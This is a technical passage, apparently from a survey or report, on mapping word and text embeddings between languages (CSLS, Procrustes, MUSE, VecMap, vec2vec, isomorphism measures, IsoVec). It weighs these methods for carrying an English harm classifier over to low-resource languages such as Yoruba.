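CSLS(Wx, y) = 2cos(Wx, y) − r(Wx) − r(y)

Here r(Wx) is the average cosine between the mapped word and its ten nearest English words, and r(y) is the average cosine between the English word y and its ten nearest mapped words. A hub has many close neighbours, so its r is high, which lowers its score.

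Suppose a mapped word has a cosine of 0.70 with a hub and 0.65 with its true translation. A plain lookup picks the hub. Let r be 0.68 for the hub, 0.50 for the true translation and 0.55 for the mapped word. CSLS then scores the hub 1.40 − 0.55 − 0.68 = 0.17 and the true translation 1.30 − 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.25, so it picks the true translation.

Conneau and colleagues fitted rotations with dictionaries of 5,000 source words and tested each one on 1,500 words, with 200,000 candidates to choose from. These are the percentages of correct translations into English:

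| From | Nearest neighbour | CSLS |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 77.3 | 82.9 |
| French | 76.1 | 82.4 |
| German | 67.7 | 72.4 |
| Russian | 58.2 | 63.7 |
| Chinese | 30.2 | 36.7 |
| Esperanto | 20.4 | 25.3 |

The gain is about 5 or 6 points in every case. An earlier correction by Smith and colleagues, the inverted softmax, ranks candidates higher if they would translate back to the original word. It did slightly worse than CSLS when translating into English from Spanish, French and German, and slightly better from the other three languages.

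Both corrections change only the search for the nearest word after mapping, not W itself. A harm classifier takes the mapped vector directly and never runs that search, so CSLS would not change its scores. CSLS is useful for checking a map and for finding new dictionary entries. But it raises the Spanish map's accuracy from 77.3% to 82.9% without changing the map, so the higher figure doesn't mean the map would work better in a filter.

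### English and Yoruba

Yoruba has over 50 million speakers and few language-technology resources. In *Edeflip*, Abioye and Ge (2025) fitted a rotation from English to Yoruba with 3,693 word pairs from an online dictionary. They used a million English word vectors and tried two sets of Yoruba vectors. One had 21,730 vectors trained on Yoruba Wikipedia, where many words lack the marks that distinguish Yoruba letters and tones, and many are English. The other had 113,572 vectors trained on news and websites with correct spelling.

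They fitted the map with and without centring and normalising, then looked up the nearest neighbours of about 160 English words. The table gives the percentage of those words with a correct translation among their nearest one, five or ten neighbours.

| Yoruba vectors | Centred and normalised | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | No | 10.56 | 18.01 | 21.74 |
| Wikipedia | Yes | 12.42 | 19.25 | 25.47 |
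| Curated text | No | 6.88 | 11.88 | 14.38 |
| Curated text | Yes | 19.38 | 23.75 | 29.38 |

With the curated vectors, preparation raised the number of words translated correctly at the first attempt from 11 to 31, an increase too large to attribute to chance. With the Wikipedia vectors, the number rose from 17 to 20, which could easily be due to chance. After preparation, the curated vectors did better than the Wikipedia vectors, but the test was so small that this difference is suggestive at best.

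Abioye and Ge observe that the unprepared Yoruba vectors were much further apart than the English ones. But scale alone shouldn't matter, because multiplying every Yoruba vector by the same number changes neither UVᵀ nor any cosine. The improvement more likely came from centring the vectors or from evening out their lengths within each language. Abioye and Ge did both together, so we can't separate the effects.

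Even the best Yoruba result is far below the 77% that Conneau and colleagues reached from English into Spanish with the same plain lookup. The Yoruba vectors come from much less text, and Yoruba is much less like English than Spanish is. The dictionary doesn't seem to be the main problem, since 3,693 pairs is not many fewer than the 5,000 words that worked well for Spanish.

Some of the errors would hurt a filter less than the percentages suggest. For "sea", the nearest neighbours in the Wikipedia vectors included the Yoruba words for "water" and "travel", which count as misses but are on the right subject. A classifier might cope with misses like these. Without two lines of preprocessing, the curated vectors gave words for "old age" and "the only one", and misses of that kind would make a classifier's scores meaningless.

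## Fitting the map without any word list

The Procrustes formula computes the rotation from matched pairs of word vectors, which a word list supplies. Without a list, the computer has only two clouds of points, one per language, and must find the pairs and the rotation together. Unsupervised methods, which use no translations, start with a rough guess based on the shapes of the clouds. They then improve it by alternating between two steps: finding pairs by nearest-neighbour lookup under the current rotation, and recomputing the rotation from those pairs.

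### Making the first guess

In their program MUSE, Conneau and colleagues get the first guess by adversarial training, which sets two models against each other. One is the map W. The other is the discriminator, a small neural network that takes a vector and estimates the probability that it is a mapped foreign word and not a real English one. Training lowers the discriminator's loss,

L = −mean log P(mapped | Wx) − mean log P(English | y)

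where x runs over the foreign words and y over the English ones. The loss is low when the discriminator gives the right answer a high probability. The loss for W is the same with the two answers swapped, so W improves when the discriminator gets things wrong. The computer alternates between the two in small steps, using only the 50,000 most frequent words of each language. After each step on W, the update

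W ← (1 + β)W − β(WWᵀ)W, with β = 0.01

keeps W close to a rotation. If W is already orthogonal, WWᵀ is the identity and the update changes nothing.

Once the discriminator does no better than chance, the mapped cloud covers the English one. This doesn't guarantee that each word is mapped to its translation, since a nearly symmetrical cloud could fit in more than one position.

In *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings*, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2018) start from each word's similarities to the other words in its own language. These similarities don't depend on the axes of the embedding space, so they are comparable across languages, but they can't be matched one by one without knowing which words correspond. Their program, VecMap, therefore sorts each word's similarities from highest to lowest and pairs the words across languages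 whose sorted lists match best.

Suppose "two" has a similarity of 0.8 to "three" and 0.1 to "dog", while "three" and "dog" have a similarity of 0.2. If we include each word's similarity of 1 to itself, the sorted lists are (1, 0.8, 0.1) for "two", (1, 0.8, 0.2) for "three" and (1, 0.2, 0.1) for "dog". If Italian has exactly the same geometry, the Italian word with the list (1, 0.8, 0.1) must be "due". But the lists for "two" and "three" differ by only 0.1 in one entry, so a little noise would swap them.

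With real English and Italian vectors, the first dictionary is only 0.52% accurate, but it still contains a weak signal. The average cosine between true translations was 0.112 after this step, compared with 0.009 for a random map and 0.582 for the best map fitted on known translations.

Grave, Joulin and Berthet (2018), in *Unsupervised Alignment of Embeddings with Wasserstein Procrustes*, write the whole task as one problem:

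minimise ‖WX − YP‖² over W and P

X and Y hold the two languages' vectors as columns, and W is orthogonal. The permutation matrix P reorders the English words to pair each with one foreign word. The smallest possible sum of squared distances between paired points is the squared Wasserstein distance between the two clouds, which gives the method its name. Requiring one-to-one pairs makes the problem manageable, although real languages don't match that way. The program draws 500 words from each language, finds the best matching under the current W, adjusts W slightly to suit that matching, and repeats with new draws, which later become larger.

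This procedure also needs W to have a reasonable starting value. Grave and colleagues compute one from the 2,500 most frequent words by solving an easier version of the matching problem. This version compares similarities within each language, much as VecMap does, and allows a word's match to be split among several words. They tested this on two sets of English vectors trained with different numbers of neighbouring words as context. The program correctly matched 39% of moderately frequent words from a random start and 98.7% from the computed one.

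### The refinement loop

All three methods then run the same loop. The computer pairs words that are close under the current map, often keeping only those that are each other's nearest neighbour. It solves the Procrustes problem for those pairs to get a new map, then repeats both steps with that map until the result stops improving.

MUSE's results show how much the loop adds. These are the percentages of words that Conneau and colleagues translated correctly into English, with CSLS lookup throughout:

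| From | Discriminator only | After refinement | Rotation from a 5,000-word dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 79.7 | 83.3 | 82.9 |
| French | 71.2 | 82.1 | 82.4 |
| German | 66.4 | 72.2 | 72.4 |
| Russian | 48.1 | 59.1 | 63.7 |
| Chinese | 28.3 | 31.4 | 36.7 |
| Esperanto | 16.6 | 25.6 | 25.3 |

For four of the six languages, the refined map is about as good as the dictionary map. The comparison favours MUSE, though, because the dictionary map didn't go through the refinement loop.

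The loop needs an initial guess to improve on. Suppose two languages each have four words on a circle, at 0°, 90°, 180° and 280°, so the correct rotation is 0°. If the first guess is off by 30°, the words land at 30°, 120°, 210° and 310°. Each is still closest to its true translation, so a single Procrustes step corrects the map.

If the first guess is 70° off, the words land at 70°, 160°, 250° and 350°, and each is closest to the next word along. Procrustes then finds the rotation that best fits those wrong pairs, which is 90°. Looking up the neighbours again gives the same pairs, so the loop stops with every word mistranslated, even though the average cosine between paired words is 0.992, which looks like an excellent fit.

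That last number matters because MUSE has no translations to check against, so it uses a similar figure to choose among its training runs. It translates the 10,000 most frequent words, averages the cosine between each word and its supposed translation, and keeps the map with the highest average. In the run that Conneau and colleagues plot, this average tracked the true accuracy. Real vocabularies are far less symmetrical than four points on a circle, so the measure is probably a decent way to compare runs, though a high value doesn't prove that a map is right.

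VecMap adds randomness to avoid wrong solutions. Each time the loop pairs words, it ignores a random share of the similarities, so the pairs keep changing. This share starts at 90% and shrinks as progress stalls. VecMap failed on English–Finnish when Artetxe and colleagues removed this randomness, and on all four of their language pairs when they instead started from a random dictionary.

Machine translation has a similar problem. Some systems learn without translated sentences by translating a sentence and then learning to recover the original from their own output. *Ensemble Self-Training for Unsupervised Machine Translation* (2026) found that this often fails when the model starts with little ability in the languages. The remedy was to mix in about 2% random sentence pairs, which at least show the model what language to write in.

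### Failures across many languages

Wikipedia editions in different languages cover many of the same subjects, which makes their word vectors unusually easy to align. Artetxe and colleagues therefore compared the programs on vectors trained mostly on web pages and news. They ran each program ten times per language pair and counted a run as usable if its accuracy was above 5%. With its default settings, MUSE produced a usable map from English to German in nine runs, to Spanish in six, to Italian in three and to Finnish in none. VecMap succeeded in all 40 runs, with average accuracies from 33% for Finnish to 48% for German. For three of the four pairs, it beat every earlier method that used a dictionary.

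Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Really Need Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Embeddings?*, suspected that this comparison was unfair because the dictionary methods mostly lacked VecMap's loop and vector processing. They gave both kinds of method the same steps and tested them on 15 languages, including Basque, Georgian, Korean, Thai and Turkish, in all 210 directions. They ran the methods without a word list five times in each direction.

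The score is the mean reciprocal rank. A test word counts 1 if its correct translation comes first in the lookup, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/10 if it comes tenth, and so on. In 87 of the 210 directions, VecMap without a word list scored 0.01 or less. It failed in all 14 directions from Korean, all 14 from Thai and 10 of the 14 from Basque. With 500 or 1,000 word pairs to start from, the same steps didn't fail in any direction, and they beat the version without a list in all 210. Some of the directions that had failed:

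| Direction | No word list | 500 pairs | 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian to Basque | 0.005 | 0.245 | 0.279 |
| Finnish to Korean | 0.000 | 0.192 | 0.211 |
| Indonesian to Thai | 0.000 | 0.188 | 0.226 |
| Korean to Turkish | 0.000 | 0.264 | 0.279 |
| Turkish to Thai | 0.000 | 0.109 | 0.137 |

The short list is enough only because the loop uses it to find thousands more pairs. A rotation fitted once on 1,000 pairs averaged only 0.071, compared with 0.201 on 5,000. The most reliable version of the loop also whitened and reweighted the vectors of both languages, so it too would require retraining the English classifier. With only length scaling, the loop still worked from 1,000 pairs in all but one direction, but it was less accurate. From Bulgarian, for instance, it averaged 0.203 instead of 0.341.

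The count of 87 is weak evidence of how often a map into English would fail, because none of the 15 languages is English. All 15 also had ready-made vectors for up to 200,000 words, far more than many low-resource languages have. The method would probably do worse on a language with less text, because the starting guess depends entirely on the geometry of the vectors.

Unsupervised methods also work poorly when the two languages' texts cover different subjects. Vulić and colleagues trained vectors on parliamentary debates, Wikipedia and medical documents, then tried to align English with three other languages. Without a word list, VecMap succeeded only for English and Spanish, and only when both sets of vectors came from the same kind of text. With 500 word pairs, it succeeded every time. The mismatch would be at least as large between an English harm filter trained on social media and a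 target language whose text is mostly news and scripture.

In *On the Robustness of Unsupervised and Semi-supervised Cross-lingual Word Embedding Learning*, Doval, Camacho-Collados and colleagues (2019) also doubt that good maps are always possible with little supervision, so their caution applies to very short word lists as well as to having no list.

Some evidence suggests, however, that raw text in two languages can be enough to move a classifier between them. *Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Part-of-Speech Tagging with Monolingual Corpora Only* (2026) labelled words as nouns, verbs and so on in 28 language pairs, and did about as well as a method that used real parallel sentences. It used unsupervised machine translation to produce artificial parallel sentences and carried the labels across those, so it doesn't show that a vector map would have worked.

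### From words to whole texts

Newer methods do the same for text encoders, which turn a whole sentence or passage into one vector. Most words have a counterpart in another language's vocabulary, but in two collections of sentences, there may be no sentence in one that translates a sentence in the other. Matching only the given points is useless in that case, so the method has to learn a map that also works on new texts.

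Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, fit the map without a word list using a system called vec2vec. One neural network maps each encoder's vectors into a shared space, and another maps them from there into either encoder's own space. Discriminators like the one in MUSE compare the two encoders' vectors, both in the shared space and after translation. Training also penalises the networks if a vector changes after a round trip through the shared space or through the other encoder's space, or if translation changes the dot products between vectors. These penalties appear to be essential. On one pair of encoders, removing either the penalty for the round trip between encoders or the one for dot products cut the match rate from 91% to zero.

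Each system trained on two separate sets of a million short passages, one set per encoder. In the test, a translation counted as correct if the translated vector was closest, out of 8,192 candidates, to the other encoder's vector for the same text. Across 20 directions between five encoders, 82% to 100% of translations were correct. Six of those directions add little, because the encoders came from the same base model and their vectors matched at least 99% of the time without translation. In the other 14, translation raised the match rate from about 0% to between 82% and 100%.

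The system needs plenty of text for both encoders. When Jha and colleagues kept a million vectors from one encoder but cut the other's to 50,000, the match rate fell from 92% to 81%, and with 10,000 it fell to 1%. Training took between one and seven days on a graphics processor. It was also unstable, so they ran it from several starting points and kept the best result. An engineer without paired texts would have to pick the best run without being able to check any matches.

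On tweets, a kind of text absent from training, the match rate was still 53% to 100%. On hospital records, it ranged from 1% to 60% between encoders with different base models. Jha and colleagues also guessed each tweet's topic by finding the closest topic name. The translated vectors gave the right topic 24% to 38% of the time and the genuine ones 24% to 34%, so the translation preserved the information this simple classifier used. But for diagnoses in the hospital records, the translated vectors usually did much worse than the genuine ones.

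*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) gets similar or better match rates with a single matrix and no discriminator. It groups each encoder's vectors into 20 clusters, then matches clusters across encoders by comparing the similarities between clusters within each encoder. It repeats this 30 times because individual matchings are often wrong. It then represents each text by its cosine similarities to the matched cluster centres. These representations are comparable across encoders, so the program can pair each text with the average of its 50 closest counterparts, solve Procrustes and run the refinement loop. The final matrix is an average of successive rotations, so it is close to a rotation but not exactly one.

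Dar used 60,000 passages, kept 8,192 for testing and divided the rest between the two encoders, which left about 26,000 each. The match rate was 96% to 100% in every direction, with almost no variation over three runs. Each run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. One pair of encoders often gave a poor map until Dar raised the number of clusters to 30. The map was still occasionally poor after that, but even then it matched about 90% of texts.

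Both sets of experiments use only English text, although one of the encoders is multilingual. The passages all come from the same collection of questions and Wikipedia answers. The two samples are random draws from that collection, so they cover the same subjects in the same proportions. Samples of English and a low-resource language wouldn't have this advantage, and the failures with mismatched word vectors suggest that it matters a great deal.

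A suitable rotation may still exist across languages. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) found that a single rotation could map internal vectors between language models that were each trained on only one language. The match improved with more training data, larger models and more closely related languages. But they fitted the rotation on parallel sentences, so their result doesn't show that a program could find it without such sentences. A low-resource language would also need enough text to train a good encoder of its own, which takes much more text than training word vectors does.

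### How often there is text but no word list

These methods would be most useful for a language with enough text to train word vectors but no dictionary. Such languages must be very rare, since PanLex has word lists for about 1,300 language varieties even by the low count that Vulić and colleagues give, eight times the number with ready-made fastText vectors. They took their word pairs from PanLex and found enough for all 210 directions, including Basque to Thai. Some entries in any such collection will be wrong or missing from the vectors' vocabulary, so the usable list will be shorter.

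Where no word list exists, a bilingual speaker could write one by translating 500 common words, which would take just over eight hours at a word a minute. The project will need a bilingual speaker anyway to check the filter.

The most likely exceptions are kinds of writing that dictionaries don't cover, such as Hindi in Latin letters, chat slang, or text that mixes two languages. People post a lot of this text, much of it abusive, and a standard dictionary might match few of its spellings. But people who write this way know what the words mean, so here too it would be safer to start with a few hundred pairs made by hand than with none.

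## Whether the embedding spaces of different languages have the same shape

Procrustes always returns the best rotation for a word list, but that rotation may still align the two spaces poorly if they violate the isomorphism assumption, which requires the distances within them to match. Researchers can check this assumption in several ways, but they disagree about why it so often fails.

### Exact and approximate isomorphism

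Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the vectors of some words in one language, and y₁, y₂ and so on the vectors of their translations, with both sets centred. A rotation or reflection can carry every xᵢ exactly onto its yᵢ if, and only if,

‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ = ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖ for every pair of words i and j.

Two embedding spaces have the same shape if the distances between words in one equal the distances between their translations in the other. Mathematicians call this an isometry. Language researchers usually say "isomorphism", and Marchisio, Verma and colleagues (2022) note in *IsoVec* that they use the word loosely, for degrees of geometric similarity. Two spaces are approximately isomorphic if these distances nearly match, so that some rotation brings each word close to its translation.

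The embedding spaces of two languages rarely match exactly, even in small samples of words. In *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) drew nearest-neighbour graphs, in which each word is a point with a line to the word most similar to it. Two graphs match, or are isomorphic, if their lines join corresponding points. The graph of the ten most frequent English words on Wikipedia didn't match the graph of their German translations, and the graphs for the ten most frequent nouns didn't match either. Only one of ten random samples of frequent English nouns had the same graph as its Spanish translations.

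This test is very strict. Suppose "cat" has a cosine of 0.71 with "dog" and 0.70 with "horse", while the cosines for the equivalent Spanish words are 0.70 and 0.71. The line from "cat" then goes to "dog" in English and to the word for "horse" in Spanish, even though a rotation could fit the two spaces almost perfectly. A useful measure has to show how large the mismatch is.

### Three measures of the match

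Søgaard and colleagues compare the overall structure of the two graphs through their eigenvalues. They write each graph as a matrix A, with a 1 wherever a line joins two words and a 0 elsewhere. A second matrix D has the number of lines at each word along its diagonal. The difference L = D − A is called the Laplacian. Its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches the vectors whose direction it preserves, depend on how the graph is connected but not on the order of the words. For each language, they count how many of the largest eigenvalues it takes to reach 90% of the total. With k as the smaller of the two counts, the measure is

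Δ = (λ₁ − μ₁)² + (λ₂ − μ₂)² + … + (λₖ − μₖ)²

where the λs are one language's eigenvalues and the μs the other's, both from largest to smallest.

For example, if lines join three words in a chain, the eigenvalues are 3, 1 and 0. If they join the words in a triangle, the eigenvalues are 3, 3 and 0. The two largest are enough in both cases, so Δ = (3 − 3)² + (1 − 3)² = 4.

Identical graphs give Δ = 0, but some pairs of different graphs do too, so a low value doesn't prove that two graphs match. Δ also has no upper limit and depends on how many words the graph contains, so values from different studies aren't comparable.

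Søgaard and colleagues calculated Δ from graphs of ten words and their translations. They then mapped the full vocabularies once with MUSE, which uses no word list, and once with a rotation fitted on words spelled the same in both languages. The last two columns give the percentage of words translated correctly.

| Languages | Δ | No word list | Identical spellings as anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 2.07 | 81.9 | 82.6 |
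| English–Polish | 2.56 | 46.8 | 52.6 |
| English–Turkish | 3.14 | 32.7 | 39.2 |
| English–Hungarian | 3.27 | 45.1 | 46.6 |
| Estonian–Finnish | 3.98 | 29.6 | 24.4 |
| English–Greek | 5.01 | 0.1 | 43.0 |
| English–Estonian | 6.61 | 0.0 | 31.5 |
| English–Finnish | 7.33 | 0.1 | 28.0 |

Δ correlates strongly with accuracy without a word list (0.89 in absolute value), though there are only eight language pairs and three have accuracy near zero. For anyone who has anchors, the accuracy in the last column matters more. It falls as the shapes diverge but doesn't collapse.

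*Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces* (Patra, Moniz and colleagues, 2019) instead measures the worst mismatch, using the Gromov–Hausdorff distance. The ordinary Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any point in either space to the nearest point in the other. The Gromov–Hausdorff distance is the smallest Hausdorff distance that any rotation, reflection or shift can achieve. If two words are 1 apart in English and 1.4 apart in another language, the best placement centres one pair on the other. This leaves a gap of 0.2 at each end, so the Gromov–Hausdorff distance is 0.2.

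Calculating this exactly for thousands of words would take too long, so Patra and colleagues estimated a lower bound from the 5,000 most frequent words of each language. Between English and other languages, the bound was 0.17 for French, 0.20 for Spanish, 0.34 for Ukrainian, 0.44 for Russian, 0.50 for Hindi and 0.92 for Korean. Over nine language pairs, it correlated more strongly than Δ with the accuracy of MUSE (0.87 versus 0.61 in absolute value) and of a method that uses a word list (0.74 versus 0.52).

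Relational similarity, a simpler measure that requires a word list, compares the cosines between words of one language with the cosines between their translations. *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?* (Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard, 2020) uses it alongside the other two measures. Suppose the English cosines are 0.8 for "two" and "three", 0.1 for "two" and "dog", and 0.2 for "three" and "dog", while the cosines for their translations are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.15. The correlation between these two lists is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. However, correlation ignores scale. If every cosine between different words were half as large in the other language, the correlation would still be 1, even though no rotation could match the two sets of vectors exactly.

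Different measures of how similar two embedding spaces are often rank languages differently. *Bilingual Lexicon Induction for Low-Resource Languages using Graph Matching via Optimal Transport* (2022) compared 16 languages with English and found a correlation of only 0.43 between the rankings by Gromov–Hausdorff distance and by Δ. Macedonian was the second closest to English by Gromov–Hausdorff distance but the eleventh by Δ, and Estonian was the furthest by Gromov–Hausdorff distance but the sixth closest by Δ. A single value from one measure is therefore weak evidence that a rotation will work for a new language.

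### What the Procrustes bound guarantees

Maystre and colleagues proved how well the best rotation must do when the two shapes nearly match. Take the difference between xᵢ·xⱼ and yᵢ·yⱼ for every pair of words, square the differences, average them and take the square root. Call the result δ. After the best rotation, the mean squared distance between a word and its translation is at most

√(2D) · δ

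where D is the number of dimensions.

For D = 300, the factor √600 is about 24.5. Two unrelated vectors of length 1 have a cosine of about 0, so the squared distance between them is about 2. The bound reaches 2 when δ is about 0.08, and above that it allows words to be as far from their translations as from unrelated words. The bound guarantees an average cosine of 0.9 between words and their translations, which is a mean squared distance of 0.2, only if δ is 0.008 or less.

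The cosines in two embedding spaces can differ by only 0.08 even when the spaces have no structure in common. In 300 dimensions, two random directions are nearly at right angles, and their cosine is typically about 1/√300, or 0.06. In two large, unrelated sets of random unit vectors, nearly all the cosines are therefore close to zero, and those in one set differ from those in the other by only about √(2/300), or 0.08.

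The bound describes the worst case, and Maystre and colleagues give an example that reaches it. Real embeddings have much more structure than random vectors. In the paper's comparison of seven text encoders, the distances after rotation were well below the bound for all 21 pairs. All the encoders were given the same documents, though, so the result is little evidence about embeddings of different languages. An engineer with a word list can fit the rotation on most of the list and measure the distances on the rest, without needing the bound.

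### Different languages or too little text

Early researchers mostly attributed differences in shape to the languages themselves. Finnish and Estonian build long words out of many endings and have more than ten grammatical cases, and Søgaard and colleagues suspected that this changes the shape of the space. The Finnish Wikipedia they used had only 12 million words, compared with 363 million for Spanish, so they tried again with a Finnish collection of 1.7 billion words. MUSE still produced no correct translations. Patra and colleagues also concluded that the assumption of similar shapes holds less well the more distantly related the languages are.

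But Søgaard and colleagues also found large drops in MUSE's accuracy that differences between the languages can't explain. Cutting the English and Spanish text to 1.1 million sentences each lowered accuracy from 81% to 47%. Changing the training method for the Spanish embeddings alone, from predicting a word's neighbours to predicting the word from its neighbours, lowered it from 82% to zero.

Swedish is also hard to reconcile with the view that differences between the languages themselves cause the mismatch. It belongs to the same family as English, yet Patra and colleagues measured a Gromov–Hausdorff distance of 0.46 between the two, larger than the distance from English to Russian or Ukrainian. Their vectors came from Wikipedia, where a bot wrote most of the Swedish articles, as Vulić and colleagues point out. That could well explain the distance, although nobody seems to have tested it.

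The languages least like English also tend to have the least text, so Vulić and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these two factors. Maps from English were more accurate for languages with larger Wikipedias, with a correlation of 0.72. To isolate the effect of the amount of text, they took small samples from well-resourced languages. A Spanish sample of 50,000 sentences, or 1.3 million words, is about the size of the Amharic, Yoruba or Khmer Wikipedia, and one of 500,000 sentences is comparable to the Telugu or Afrikaans Wikipedia.

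They trained vectors on Spanish, Arabic and Japanese samples of 10,000 to 15 million sentences, then aligned each set with vectors from the full English Wikipedia, using 1,000 or 5,000 word pairs. In all three languages, both similarity in shape and translation accuracy rose with the amount of text. For frequent Spanish words, accuracy levelled off at 1 to 2 million sentences, but for rarer words it kept rising until about 10 million.

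Training time had a similar effect. Vectors saved later in training were closer to English in shape and gave better translations, with no clear sign that the improvement was levelling off. Developers usually run the same number of passes over the text for every language, so a language with little text gets fewer updates. But the earliest saved vectors had also been trained on less text, so the result doesn't show that extra passes over a small collection would help as much.

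Their most convincing experiment aligned two sets of English vectors trained on different amounts of text. It showed that too little text can cause mismatches even within one language. The map sent every frequent word to itself only once the smaller collection had 1 million sentences, and every rarer word only at 5 million. These are about 20 and 100 times the size of the Yoruba Wikipedia.

To control for subject matter as well, Vulić and colleagues compared Spanish with Basque, Galician and Quechua, whose speakers live in similar regions and might write about similar things. They cut the Spanish text to the same size as the other language's, then matched the topics using articles that exist in both. Finally, they reduced words to their dictionary forms to remove differences in word endings. The scores are mean reciprocal ranks for maps from English, with Spanish first in each cell:

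| Training text | Spanish / Basque | Spanish / Galician | Spanish / Quechua |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Wikipedia | 0.757 / 0.466 | 0.757 / 0.689 | 0.572 / 0.066 |
| Random samples of equal size | 0.662 / 0.411 | 0.680 / 0.663 | 0.037 / 0.054 |
| Equal size, matching topics | 0.663 / 0.420 | 0.669 / 0.671 | 0.081 / 0.060 |
| Equal size, matching topics, dictionary forms | 0.533 / 0.404 | 0.619 / 0.596 | 0.052 / 0.041 |

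With only 409,000 words of text, Spanish is about as hard to align with English as Quechua is. Vulić and colleagues conclude that mismatched shapes come largely from too little text and training, not from differences between languages. The Quechua and Galician results fit this conclusion but are weak tests of it, because both scores in the Quechua comparison are too low to show much difference between the languages, and Galician is very similar to Spanish.

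Differences in the amount of text and its topics explain only about a sixth of the gap between the Spanish and Basque scores, which fell from 0.291 to 0.243 when both were matched. Most of the further drop, to 0.129, came from removing word endings, which are a feature of the language itself. The gap narrowed because the Spanish score fell, while the Basque score did not rise. Tamil and Bengali show a similar pattern, with a gap of 0.101 using all the text, 0.065 after matching size and topics, and 0.031 with dictionary forms.

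Part of the remaining gap may come from how alignment is measured. The word-translation test counts the right noun in the wrong case as a mistake, which penalises languages with many word forms. *How Good is BLI as an Alignment Measure* (2025) therefore proposes scoring word stems instead. A harm filter would probably lose little accuracy if a threatening word were mapped close to the wrong form of the right English word.

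The newest evidence suggests that both grammar and the amount of text matter. When Zhou and colleagues trained single-language models on equal amounts of text, the models' internal spaces were less similar for languages with more different grammars, with a correlation of −0.64 over 36 language pairs. The spaces also became more similar with each increase in text from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. At 1,000 megabytes, models for Swahili, Amharic, Tagalog and Uzbek scored between 0.80 and 0.84 for similarity to the English model, on a scale up to 1, while a control with mismatched sentences scored 0.24 to 0.41. None of these languages is much like English, so a different grammar doesn't prevent a good match when there is enough text.

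### What each cause means for a low-resource language

If the main problem is too little text, the engineer should collect more before working on a better map. The new text should cover the same subjects as the English text, and the engineer should use the same training program for both languages. The extra text would probably help most with rarer words, such as many slurs and threats.

If the main problem is the language itself, more text will help only up to a point. The engineer then needs a way to bring the two spaces closer together, or a method that doesn't rely on their having the same shape.

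The English–English experiment suggests a way to tell which problem is worse. An engineer with 2 million words of Yoruba could train English vectors on 2 million words about similar subjects, then align them with the full English vectors. The accuracy of that alignment is roughly the highest that this amount of text allows. If the Yoruba alignment is nearly as accurate, collecting more text would help most. If it is much less accurate, the language or the quality of the text is also part of the problem. For most low-resource languages, text is probably so scarce that the engineer will face the shortage first.

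### Repairs and what they require

Some researchers try to change the shapes of the embedding spaces, while others accept an imperfect match. *Effective vocabulary expansion of multilingual language models for extremely low-resource languages* (2026) still aligns word vectors with a dictionary and a rotation, but relaxes the assumption that the spaces are isomorphic.

The easiest fix is to use fewer dimensions. When Søgaard and colleagues trained vectors with 40 dimensions instead of 300, MUSE's accuracy at translating words from English rose from about zero to 14% for Estonian, 15% for Finnish and 24% for Greek. *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2020) also found that Δ falls sharply with fewer dimensions. But with 40 dimensions, MUSE's accuracy for Spanish fell from 82% to 50%, so the shorter vectors had lost useful detail. The engineer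 would also have to retrain the harm classifier on 40-dimensional English vectors.

Patra and colleagues instead don't require the map to be an exact rotation. They penalise it when a word mapped to the other language and back doesn't return to its starting point, and combine this penalty with a word list and a discriminator like the one in MUSE. Their map translated 39.9% of words correctly from English to Korean and 38.1% to Hindi, compared with 37.5% and 37.3% for a method that used only the word list to choose its pairs. These gains are small given how much the shapes of the embedding spaces differ in both language pairs.

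**Training towards the English space.** IsoVec keeps the English vectors fixed and changes how the other language's vectors are learned. The training loss is

(1 − β) · (usual word2vec loss) + β · (mismatch with English)

where β sets how much weight the mismatch gets. In the most accurate version, each word in the dictionary starts at the vector of its English translation. During training, the program keeps solving the Procrustes problem for the dictionary pairs and adds the remaining distance to the loss. Marchisio and colleagues used 6,000 to 7,000 word pairs for this. Another version needs none, because it compares only the sorted cosines among the 2,000 most frequent words of each language.

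They tested IsoVec on 8 to 15 million words of news per language. In a harder test, the English vectors came from web pages and a different training program. The table gives the percentage of words translated correctly into English, first with ordinary training and then with IsoVec and a word list:

| Language | English vectors from news | English vectors from web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 15.2 → 16.9 | 10.5 → 15.5 |
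| Ukrainian | 14.4 → 17.1 | 10.0 → 17.3 |
| Tamil | 11.6 → 11.8 | 8.4 → 10.9 |

IsoVec helps most when the two languages' texts differ. In the web-page test without a word list, ordinary training produced no correct translations, while IsoVec produced 13.5% for Bengali, 13.1% for Ukrainian and 6.8% for Tamil. Even the best of these maps mistranslates more than four words in five. Because the English vectors stay fixed during training, an existing classifier could in principle be kept. But Marchisio and colleagues made their final maps with VecMap, which transforms both languages, so these scores don't show what a plain rotation would achieve.

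Their results also cast doubt on using the shape measures to choose between training runs that produce similar maps, though the measures seem good enough to tell Spanish from Korean. Directly optimising relational similarity raised it from 0.27 to 0.47 for Tamil, but translation accuracy fell from 11.6% to 10.3%. Within each language, higher relational similarity wasn't associated with better translations.

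Given enough translated sentences, an engineer can train both languages' vectors jointly, so that each word's vector is trained to predict the words around its translation as well as its own neighbours. *Analyzing the Limitations of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Mappings* (Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues, 2019) compared this with separate training and mapping on the same text. For Finnish and English, joint training raised accuracy from 26.3% to 65.2% and lowered Δ from 115.9 to 28.9. Accuracy rose less for Spanish (65.4% to 68.7%) and Italian (64.1% to 71.5%). After joint training, Finnish matched English about as well as the other languages did, so its grammar doesn't rule out a good shared space.

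The comparison favours joint training because that method used the sentence pairs, while the mapping had neither the pairs nor a word list. The English side of the Finnish collection alone had 55 million words, which is far more translated text than most low-resource languages have. Joint training also produces new English vectors, so the engineer has to retrain the harm classifier.

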